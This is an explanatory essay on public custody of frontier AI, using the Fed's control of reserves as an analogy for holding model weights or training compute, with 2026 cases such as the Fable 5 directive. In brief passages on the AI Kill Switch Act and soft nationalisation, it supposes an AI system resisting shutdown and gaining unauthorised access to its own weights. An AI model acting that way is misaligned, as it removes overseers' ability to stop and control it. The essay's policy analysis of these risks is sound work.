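# Public Custody of Frontier AI Models and Training Compute

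## How a central bank controls money, and what AI overseers lack

Public custody of frontier AI is an arrangement in which a public body holds the most capable AI models, or the computing power that trains them, so that nobody can use them without its action or consent. Proposals include state-owned data centres, depositing a model's files with a third party, and national and international laboratories. Governments that oversee AI today mostly regulate private companies instead, through rules, inspections and orders. A central bank also gives orders to banks, but much of its power comes from issuing the money that banks use to pay one another.

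On 10 December 2025 the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, voted to lower the interest rate it pays on the balances banks keep with it. The new rate of 3.65% took effect the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Implementation Note issued December 10, 2025* (2025). No bank had to agree to the change or carry it out. Six months later, when the US Commerce Department wanted to keep foreign nationals from accessing two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it had to write to Anthropic, the company that makes them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the directive on 12 June and disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The CADE Project noted in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) that the directive did not order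 a general shutdown.

The order worked quickly, which shows that such orders can be effective. But the company did all the work of carrying it out, and the result was much broader than what the government had asked for. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stayed with Anthropic throughout. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the restrictions ended on 30 June after talks in which the company made promises about security. They added that the episode had raised legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to a model at all.

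The European Union's AI Act gives its overseer a similar power. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request providers" to restrict the sale of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. This power began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The Commission also depends on the company for information. It asks the provider for documents under the European Commission's *Article 91*, and for access to the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*. Providers that refuse can be fined, which makes these requests much stronger than the word suggests, but a fine does not itself withdraw a model.

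### Base money and the rate on reserves

Base money consists of notes and reserves, which are the balances banks keep at the central bank. Only the central bank can create it. When the Federal Reserve wants more reserves in the system, it buys government bonds and pays by crediting banks' accounts, as its *Interest on Reserve Balances (IORB) Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Commercial banks create the deposits in ordinary bank accounts when they lend, and each deposit is a claim on base money. *Central Banks*, a course text with some sympathy for private note issue, describes the central bank's monopoly as legal rather than physical. Other currencies may circulate, but the law requires creditors to accept the official one in payment of debts.

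The monopoly lets the central bank set a price. Mundo Now's *Fed Holds Interest Rates Steady at 3.75%-4%; Two Officials Back Hike* (2026) gives the rate on reserves in autumn 2026 as 3.90%. A bank with spare reserves can earn that rate without risk by leaving them at the Fed overnight, so it will not usually lend them for less. If a lender does offer money at 3.50%, a bank can borrow $100 million, leave it at the Fed and keep the difference, about $1,100 a night or $400,000 a year. Other banks see the same profit and bid for the same loan, which pushes its rate towards 3.90%.

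Now suppose a borrower offers 4.50%. Banks whose reserves earn 3.90% compete to lend to it, which pushes the rate back down. If the borrower is a bank in good standing, it can also borrow from the Fed at 4%. Economists call this kind of trading arbitrage, and the Federal Reserve (2023) says it keeps the federal funds rate, the rate on overnight loans of reserves, close to the rate the Fed pays on reserves.

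Money market funds and some other large lenders, however, cannot earn interest on reserves, so they might accept less than 3.90%. The Fed runs a separate facility for them, the overnight reverse repurchase operation, in which they lend to the Fed against securities at a rate the Fed sets. This puts a floor under rates across the market. The arrangement seems to work well in practice. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September report that the federal funds rate had stayed steady relative to the rate on reserves.

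From there the change spreads to other loans. On 16 September 2026 the Federal Open Market Committee, which decides US monetary policy, raised its target range for the federal funds rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75% and 4%. The rise made it more expensive to buy a car on credit, expand a business or carry a card balance, according to WYSO's *The Fed raises interest rates for the first time* (2026). But the Fed has less control over prices and long-term rates. Yields on ten-year government bonds, which help to set mortgage rates, passed 5% that week, partly because government and companies were both borrowing heavily. Selma Hepp, an economist whom WYSO quoted, doubted that the rise would lower gasoline prices. The Fed sets only the few rates at which banks and funds deal with it, uses those to steer the most closely related market rates, and can only influence inflation.

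Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Fed paid no interest on reserves and kept them scarce. It traded every day to adjust their quantity, and the market set their price. Congress authorised interest on reserves in 2006, according to Brookings (2026), and the Fed began to pay it in October 2008. In 2019 the Fed formally adopted the present system of ample reserves. *Implementing Monetary Policy in an "Ample-Reserves" Regime* (Ihrig, Senyuz and Weinbach, 2020) explains that under this system the Fed steers market rates mainly through the rates it sets itself and does not need to actively manage the quantity of reserves. Both methods depend on statute and on the Fed's monopoly on issuing reserves, since a sole issuer can fix either the amount or the price. If Congress took away the power to pay interest, the Fed expects that it would lose control of its policy rate until it had sold enough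 bonds to make reserves scarce again.

### Why legislatures make central banks independent

A government that controls base money can pay its bills with it, and governments have long been tempted to do so. The Bank of England began in 1694 with a loan of £1.2 million to a government at war with France. Yet most rich countries now don't let ministers set the interest rate. The best-known argument for this concerns time inconsistency. A policy that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best once other people have acted on the announcement. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general problem in 1977, and Barro and Gordon applied it to inflation in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983).

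A small model shows the mechanism. Inflation does harm, but inflation above what people expected can raise output for a while, because firms and workers have already agreed wages on the old expectation and labour becomes cheap. Write π for inflation and πᵉ for expected inflation, both in per cent. The government wants to make this loss as small as it can:

Loss = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here a measures how much the government dislikes inflation and b how much it values a surprise. People form their expectation, πᵉ, before the government chooses inflation, π. Raising inflation adds to the loss at the rate aπ and reduces it at the rate b, so the government raises inflation until aπ = b, which gives π = b/a. This choice is the same whatever people expect, so people who understand this expect b/a from the start, and nobody is surprised. With a = 1 and b = 4, the country gets 4% inflation and no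 gain in output.

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | −8 |
| 4% | 4% | 8 |
| 4% | 0% | 16 |

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government gains by breaking it (a loss of −8 rather than 0). Once they expect 4%, delivering zero causes a slump and a loss of 16, compared with 8 for delivering 4%. The government therefore ends up with 4% inflation and a loss of 8, although it could have had zero inflation and a loss of 0 if it had been able to bind itself. In a companion paper, Barro and Gordon (1983) also find, in a fuller setting, that average inflation is too high and unemployment is no lower as a result.

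A binding rule would solve the problem, and reputation can solve part of it, because wage bargainers will distrust the government next year if it cheats this year. Suppose that people who have been fooled expect inflation of b/a for one year and then trust the government again. Let q be the weight the government gives to next year's loss relative to this year's, which is likely to be low for a minister who faces an election soon. The lowest inflation the government can credibly promise is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q). This is about 0.2% with q = 0.9 and about 1.3% with q = 0.5.

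A legislature can lower inflation by delegating the decision to people who care less about a temporary boom. An official with b = 1 instead of 4 delivers 1% inflation. The legislature can also pick people with longer horizons, which is one reason the Fed's governors serve fourteen-year terms. *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (Money and Banking, 2015) adds that low inflation sometimes requires very unpopular decisions.

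The model excludes oil shocks, forecasting errors and the possibility that a legislature will take the power back under political pressure. Independence also does not protect a central bank from its own mistakes. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, said in August 2026 that the central bank was responsible for "65 months of sustained, elevated inflation". Prices that month were 3.4% higher than a year earlier, against a goal of 2%.

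Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, distinguished two kinds of independence. A central bank has instrument independence if it can choose how to reach a goal that elected politicians have set, and goal independence if it can also choose the goal. They favoured instrument independence but opposed goal independence, because steadier inflation can mean less steady output and they thought politicians should make that trade-off. A clear goal set from outside also gives the public a standard for judging the central bank. Debelle still held this view more than twenty years later, in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*.

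In practice, the Fed has instrument independence and some goal independence. Congress has told it to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, but the Federal Open Market Committee chose the 2% inflation target itself, and no formula determines how much employment the Fed should give up to meet it.

All of this depends on having a direct means of control. A legislature could give an AI regulator long terms of office, a secure budget and complete freedom to choose its methods, but the regulator would still have to rely on a company to switch off a model.

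### What there is to hold

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a very large mathematical function whose weights determine what it does with the text or images it receives. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run or alter the model. Customers normally have neither, so they send requests to servers that run the model for its developer, which is why Anthropic could cut everybody off in one evening.

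Training compute means either the chips and power that a developer uses to train a model or the number of calculations that a training run takes. The calculations are counted in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetical operation. A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than an ordinary computer could perform in a lifetime.

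In pre-training, the large first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This gives the model its general ability. In post-training, which covers the later stages, developers use chosen examples, human ratings and automatically graded tasks to shape the model's skills and behaviour, including its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Some safeguards are outside the weights. Anthropic sends certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model instead of Fable 5, as Ghaffary and Eastland describe, and a thief who copied Fable 5's weights could run the model without that safeguard.

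Private companies hold nearly all frontier models and the chips used to train them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and no one can recall. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and most of them are in data centres owned by large technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, which use some of the capacity and rent out the rest. Private money funds the expansion. The Federal Reserve's September minutes mention heavy borrowing by companies to build AI infrastructure.

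Governments deal with AI companies as customers, testers and regulators. According to Anthropic, American officials and the UK's AI Security Institute helped to test the safeguards on Fable 5 before its release. In June 2026 a request was enough to get OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the US administration had approved. Both companies are American and have a great deal to lose in a quarrel with Washington, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how a company would act if it were abroad, desperate or willing to go to court. If the overseer is weak because it holds nothing, should it hold the weights or the compute?

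## What public custody means and how it differs from regulation and ownership

People often call any large increase in state power over AI companies "nationalisation". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word can obscure as much as it explains, because the real disputes are about custody, access, release and the final say over use. It helps to separate five rights that a government might want.

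- Possession means having a working copy of the weights and the chips to run it.
- Access means being able to send the model requests or test it, usually on the developer's own servers.
- The release decision settles when outsiders may use the model, and which outsiders.
- The decision on uses settles what they may do with it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, over military uses of its models, was about this right.
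- A claim on profits usually comes from owning shares.

A government can have some of these rights without the others. The UK's AI Security Institute had access to Fable 5 when it helped test the safeguards, but it had no say over the release. A pension fund with shares in Google has a claim on the profits from Google's models but can run them only as a customer. Anyone can possess an open-weight model by downloading it, but custody also requires the ability to keep other people from using the model.

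### The two-question test

Two questions show whether a public body has custody of a model:

1. Can the overseer stop or use the model without the developer's help?
2. Can the developer use the model without the overseer's consent?

A custodian in the fullest sense answers yes to the first question and no to the second. In these questions, "can" means what is possible in practice, whatever the law says. A licensing law makes it illegal to use a model without approval and may deter a company from trying, but the company can still do it, just as a driver who has lost his licence can still drive. Custody prevents unapproved use, as keeping the driver's car keys in a police safe would prevent him from driving.

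Suppose a law made Anthropic give the government a copy of Fable 5's weights. With enough chips, officials could run the model, test it without the company watching, or retrain it for their own purposes. But they couldn't stop it, because Anthropic would still be running the original. The copy passes only half of the first question, and it fails the second because Anthropic wouldn't need anyone's consent to go on as before. A thief would also have one more place to steal the weights from. To gain custody, the government would have to restrict Anthropic's use of the original, such as by encrypting it with a key that Anthropic lacks or allowing it to run only on chips the government controls.

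A public body could also have the power to stop a model but not to use it. For example, Fable 5 could require a digital key that an official renews every morning and that works only with Anthropic's software and staff, so neither the official nor Anthropic could run the model alone. This would still count as custody, and it would give a bad government less power to abuse. Custody would depend on the daily renewal, and would end if the official handed over the key once and Anthropic could keep the decrypted weights.

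The first question is partly a matter of degree, because the answer depends on how quickly and surely the overseer could act alone. Every state arguably passes already, since it can send the police to a data centre or tell a cloud company to cut off its tenant. But a raid takes time and legal authority, and it may miss copies stored elsewhere. An order to a cloud company is still an order to a private holder, even if that holder is not the developer.

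### Public stakes in AI companies

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. About $5.7 billion of that was grant money it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*. The stake was worth roughly $41 billion in October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, which counted 43 such deals since the start of President Trump's second term.

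The Intel deal gives the government a claim on profits but very little control. When Intel announced the deal, it said the government would have no board seat and would vote as the board recommended, with limited exceptions. Intel also does not develop frontier models, so even full control of the company would not have given the government a model it could stop.

Ideas for government stakes in AI developers have not got as far. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested them to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS reporting summarised in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). In June 2026 Trump told reporters that the public might become "a partner with the companies", perhaps by receiving dividends. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no legal mechanism for this existed.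 A month later, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI had discussed a 5% stake, worth about $42 billion at Stan's valuation. The stake was still only an idea in late November, when Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* recalled Altman's suggestion that other AI companies should put similar stakes into a government-run fund. Trump was then also musing about buying part of Nvidia, but had not decided.

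Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a 50% tax on the big AI companies, payable in shares, and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund. As Ma reported, Sanders argued that this would also let the government block decisions that could harm Americans. He has a point if the shares carry votes, because a holder of half the votes can defeat any resolution that needs a majority, and its directors could press for the withdrawal of a dangerous model. But the government would still depend on the company's managers and engineers to withdraw it.

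Even full public ownership would not guarantee public custody. The managers of a state-owned developer could run a model that ministers had not approved, perhaps for some time before the ministers noticed. Conversely, a public body could hold the only key to a model owned by private shareholders, much as a bank can store a customer's jewellery without owning it.

Shares can be designed for control instead of profit. In 2025 the U.S. government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* lists this share among the government's holdings. A golden share in OpenAI could let the government veto the release of new models. That would be a strong legal right, but OpenAI would still have the weights and could break the agreement.

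Ownership might also make the government a worse overseer. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that a referee with a stake in the teams brings "a whole host of problems". If the government owned half of an $850 billion company, and withdrawing a model cut the share price by a tenth, the decision would cost the public fund $42.5 billion. A government would presumably accept that loss to avoid a catastrophe, but it might be less willing if the danger were uncertain, as it usually will be.

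### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took an unusual legal form. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as an "is informed" notice, a confidential letter telling a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department treated letting a foreign national use the models as an export, even if that person was in the United States.

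It's doubtful that the law allowed this. US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export only if someone "releases" the technology to that person. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the weights. The department itself explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release.

The department's best reply is that a foreign company with enough access could copy some of Fable 5's abilities through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the original program, yet the rules don't treat sharing it with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Giving a foreigner the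 weights probably would be a release. Export law therefore gives the government a stronger claim to control who gets the weights than who may ask the model questions. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

The decision also seems to have been based on little evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it entirely arbitrary and said it apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), without a formal test. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. Some of the relevant information may be secret, so outsiders cannot fully judge whether the government was right to worry.

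By the two-question test, the government never had custody, because Anthropic could still have used the models in its own offices. If the company had refused to switch them off for customers, the department could have sought penalties and gone to court, but the models could have kept running in the meantime. The restrictions ended within three weeks, but new ones could follow. Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

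### Voluntary review and de facto licensing

Ten days before the Fable 5 directive, Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI. It created a 30-day process in which developers may give the government access to a new model before release, and it expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing". Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute authorising it. As written, the order gives the government one of the five rights, access, and only if the company agrees.

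OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 then looked much more like licensing. The company began a limited release on 26 June and kept it limited until the administration approved a broad launch, Axios reported on 8 July. No statute required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these events as evidence that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank with little sympathy for Trump, but the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the order as a way to impose preapproval without admitting it.

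The order called for a detailed framework by 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met the deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders do not know which models it covers, or whether a participating company may also share its model with a foreign government.

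The federal office that tests models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House wanted the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

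In September the administration turned to self-policing, through a one-page accord that gives the government no new power over any model. Six companies signed it, promising safety controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have board committees review compliance by the end of January 2027.

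A company that obeys out of fear may behave, for a while, much as it would under custody. OpenAI, for example, delayed its launch. But an informal licence for releases does not control what a developer does with an unreleased model, which it can use in its own research or to help build the next one. The licence also works only while the company thinks defying it would be worse for the company than complying.

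### A FINRA for AI, and a kill switch

Some proposals would replace these improvised arrangements with law. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an AI regulator similar to FINRA, the industry body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the plan, the AI regulator would also report to the SEC. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory DeepMind, had called for a similar body.

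*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how such a body might operate. It would bind every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its board members would be independent, and the industry would elect the rest. Its staff would audit training as well as finished products, and even models used only internally would have to pass safety tests, which would address the gap in release licensing. A company could appeal a decision to the board, then to a supervising government agency, and then to a federal court. For serious violations, the agency could suspend a model already on sale.

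These considerable powers would address many of the complaints about the Fable 5 affair, but companies would still hold their own weights, and the body would work by giving them orders. Its prospects are unclear. The White House chief of staff was reviewing Bessent's plan when Thomas wrote in late July, and the administration's next public initiative was the voluntary accord.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government order AI systems shut down without taking custody of them. The bill, announced on 23 July in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if, for example, a system resisted an instruction to shut down, or if unintended behaviour caused ten deaths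 or $100 million in damage. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and the department would have no direct access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the weights so it could restart the model later.

The table applies the test to each arrangement, with two imaginary cases at the end for comparison.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Can it stop or use the model without the developer? | Can the developer use the model without its consent? | Latest known position |
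|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% of Intel | Claim on profits | No; Intel makes chips | Yes | Government holds the shares |
| 5% of OpenAI | Claim on profits | No | Yes | Idea only, November 2026 |
| Sanders bill | Half the shares and possibly votes | No; it must act through the company | Yes, though shareholders may object | Bill, June 2026 |
| Executive order and framework | Early access, if the company agrees | No | Yes, at the risk of reprisals | Order in force; framework unpublished in October 2026 |
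| Fable 5 directive | Legal control over foreign users' access | No | Yes, but not for foreign users within the law | Lifted 30 June 2026 |
| FINRA-style regulator | Tests, binding rules, power to order suspension | No | Yes, but unlawfully | Proposal, July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency orders | No | Yes, but unlawfully once the government orders a shutdown | Bill, July 2026 |
| Copy of the weights | Possession | It can use the model but not stop it | Yes | Imaginary |
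| Full custody | Exclusive control | Yes | No | Imaginary |

### Soft nationalisation

A government may not need custody if it can get the control it wants over private AI companies without buying or seizing them. Writers on AI policy call it "soft nationalisation" when a government does this by adding one control after another. The Cairo Review describes how this might happen in the United States. The government would first demand information, through tests and reports on large computing clusters. It would then require permission for certain training runs and releases, and later bring the companies into classified work and take priority in using chips and power. It would consider a formal takeover only if these measures failed or a crisis came.

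A government has good reasons to proceed like this. A takeover would raise hard questions about compensation and constitutional rights, and talented researchers might leave. The leading developers are also closely tied to cloud companies, chip suppliers and business customers. The Chinese government has much more power over its companies than Washington has, yet The Cairo Review expects it to steer them rather than seize them, because a seizure could destroy what made them useful. In the summer of 2026, American officials got what they wanted from two leading developers without owning a share in either.

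Still, those tests of the thesis were mild. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, and GPT-5.6's broad launch was delayed by 12 days. A company can go along with a delay that short. Nobody yet knows how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond to an indefinite ban on its main product. Some people who expect AI to become far more powerful also doubt that governments will stop at soft measures, because they think a frightened enough government would get around the legal and financial obstacles to a takeover.

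Under soft nationalisation, each sudden intervention also gives customers a reason to prefer open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones. Custody could make this worse, because customers would know that a public body could stop the model at any time. Published rules about when it could do so might reassure some of them.

If the thesis is right, custody would add little in an ordinary dispute with a company that expects to keep dealing with the government. It would matter when the developer would not or could not carry out an order. The company might expect to win in court, or its staff might have lost control of the system they were told to shut down. The Kill Switch Act lists a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as grounds for an emergency order, but by then the developer's security would already have failed. A separate public switch could help if the system could not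 also reach it. Custody could also cover a developer's internal use of a model, which an informal licence for releases does not.

Custody would not make the government's decisions fairer or better informed. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review. Congress could write those limits into either a licensing law or a custody law, and a licensing agency or a custodian would need good tests to know when to refuse. If a public body had held a key to Fable 5 in June 2026, it could have stopped the model without Anthropic's help, but it might still have had little evidence beyond Amazon's report.

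## Whether weights or compute can play the part of money

The comparison with central banking supports public custody only if something in AI works like base money. The argument runs as follows:

1. A central bank's control rests on being the only issuer of something that banks cannot do without.
2. Frontier weights or training compute could be such a thing.
3. The public holder could have a narrow goal and a measurable setting, as a central bank has an inflation target and an interest rate.
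4. A public holder would therefore control AI much as a central bank controls money.

The premise about central banks is largely right, since banks need reserves to pay one another and only the central bank can create them. Michael McLeay, Amar Radia and Ryland Thomas point out in the Bank of England's *Quarterly Bulletin* (2014) that British banks needed reserves even though no formal rule set how much they had to hold. Some Scottish and Northern Irish banks print their own notes, but they must hold an equal amount of Bank of England money, so their notes add nothing to the total.

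In normal times, however, the Bank only sets the price of reserves and doesn't ration them. An AI custodian would do most of its good by refusing access, for example when a planned training run looked dangerous. If it copied the Bank and sold computing time to everyone at one posted price, it would do little to stop a rich and reckless developer.

### Money, compute and weights compared

| | Base money | Training compute | Frontier weights |
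|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of creation | Almost nothing; the central bank credits an account | High; somebody must build chips, data centres and power supplies | High for the first copy, which takes a training run; almost nothing for the second |
| Does one user exclude others? | Yes | Yes, while the job runs | No |
| Ease of copying | Nobody can copy reserves, which are entries in the central bank's own ledger; forgers can copy notes with difficulty | Very hard; few firms can make the chips | Easy for anyone who has the file |
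| Loss of value with time | About 2% a year if the central bank meets its target | Over several years, as better chips appear; an unused hour is lost at once | Over months, as other developers catch up |
| Foreign substitutes | Other currencies, which people seldom use at home unless inflation is very high | Chinese chips such as Huawei's, less sought after than Nvidia's | Chinese open-weight models, some months behind |
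| One dial to turn? | Yes, the interest rate on reserves | Perhaps, the amount or price of computing time | No; each release is a separate decision |
| One target to hit? | Roughly; 2% inflation, though the Fed must also consider employment | None agreed | None agreed |

Compute is much more like base money than weights are. If Anthropic uses a chip for an hour, Google cannot use the same chip for that hour, just as two banks cannot both hold the same £1 million of reserves. Weights can be copied, so any number of companies can run the same weights at once. Stealing weights is closer to stealing the plates used to print banknotes than to stealing a banknote, because the thief can make more copies.

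*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why governments can use compute to govern AI. Large clusters are easy to detect because they put thousands of specialised chips in one place and draw a lot of power. Owners can keep people away from physical hardware. Officials can count chips and calculations. A few firms dominate the main steps in making the chips, including design and the lithography that prints the circuits. The paper also says that restricting access to trained models is much harder.

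Compute is closer to gold than to modern money in that its supply takes time to expand. Under the gold standard, the amount of gold that miners could dig up limited the amount of money, and Britain regained more control over its money supply by leaving the standard in 1931. A central bank can now create £1 billion of reserves in a moment. A custodian of compute could withhold chips just as fast, but to supply more it would have to wait for factories and power stations, unless it had kept expensive chips idle.

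Banks also need reserves every day, whereas a developer needs training compute only until its model is finished. Running a copy afterwards takes far fewer chips, and the number falls as smaller models improve. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. A custodian of training compute would therefore have considerable control over which models are trained next, but very little over the use of finished ones.

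### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The Bank of England's monopoly would mean little if anyone could issue an equally good pound a few months later. Custody of frontier weights has roughly this problem, because developers of open-weight models keep catching up with companies' private ("closed") models. How serious the problem is depends on how long they take to catch up.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which that model could plausibly have matched the frontier. That date was four months earlier on average. This standard was generous, since Epoch counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in just 5% of its resampled data. When the open model had to have the higher best estimate, the lag was six months.

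The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately, using 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that might take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, performed like closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and almost seven months earlier on the simulations. Barry's later article for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, with the leading closed models.

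Two more recent estimates point in different directions, but they could both be right, because one is a guess about the future gap and the other measures the present one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November 2026 that the gap could widen, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made distillation harder. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a fairly short lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model.

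| Estimate | Models or period | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Open-weight models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
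| Tom's Hardware | Prediction, November 2026 | General | Up to 9 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The true lag may be somewhat longer than Epoch reports. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. CAISI, the US government's testing office, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

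Many customers don't need a frontier model, though. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and office tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Open-weight models can also be dangerous even when they trail the best closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

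So a custodian of weights would control a lead of several months. This lead has some value, because AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. But the custodian couldn't hold the frontier back for much longer than the lag. Suppose it froze all American models for a year, while open-weight developers started four months behind and kept up their pace. They would catch up after four months and finish the year eight months ahead. They would probably slow down, though, because many people believe that Chinese developers learn a lot from the outputs of closed models, although several leading Chinese laboratories deny it.

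Compute is a better candidate than weights. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reportedly delayed its releases after the United States tightened the rental rules, while data centres elsewhere in Asia had spare capacity. If the reports are right, Zhipu couldn't easily replace the chips it had lost. But DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is moving its software to Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Tighter controls give others a reason to do the same. A monopoly on compute would last only while the participating countries made much better chips than everyone else, unless every country that could make good chips joined.

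### One dial, but no agreed target

A custodian could regulate the use of compute by auctioning computing time, limiting the total or capping the size of any single training run. Officials could probably count the FLOP in a run more exactly than statisticians can measure inflation.

However, the capability that a given number of FLOP can produce changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used little more than a quarter as much, yet it scored 148 on the Capabilities Index against GPT-4's 126. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 after perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than eighty times as much as Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels the Grok estimate speculative, and Kimi's developer may have learned from other companies' models, whose training compute Kimi's total would not include. Even so, a ceiling set in 2023 at GPT-4's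 training compute would have allowed a far better model three years later. The custodian would have to keep lowering the ceiling to hold models to the same capability.

When a central bank raises interest rates, the least profitable borrowing tends to stop first, which is roughly what the bank wants. But raising the price of computing time would drive out the poorest developers, who are not necessarily the most dangerous.

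Monetary policy has also had trouble targeting quantities. British policy in the 1980s aimed for steady growth in the money supply, and since 1992 the Bank of England has targeted inflation itself. That works because statisticians publish an inflation figure every month, so the Bank and its critics can see when it misses the target. AI safety has no comparable measure. The Capabilities Index measures useful abilities along with harmful ones. Counting deaths or damage would be closer to what people care about, but the worst events would be rare, so ten years without one might show only that the custodian had been lucky.

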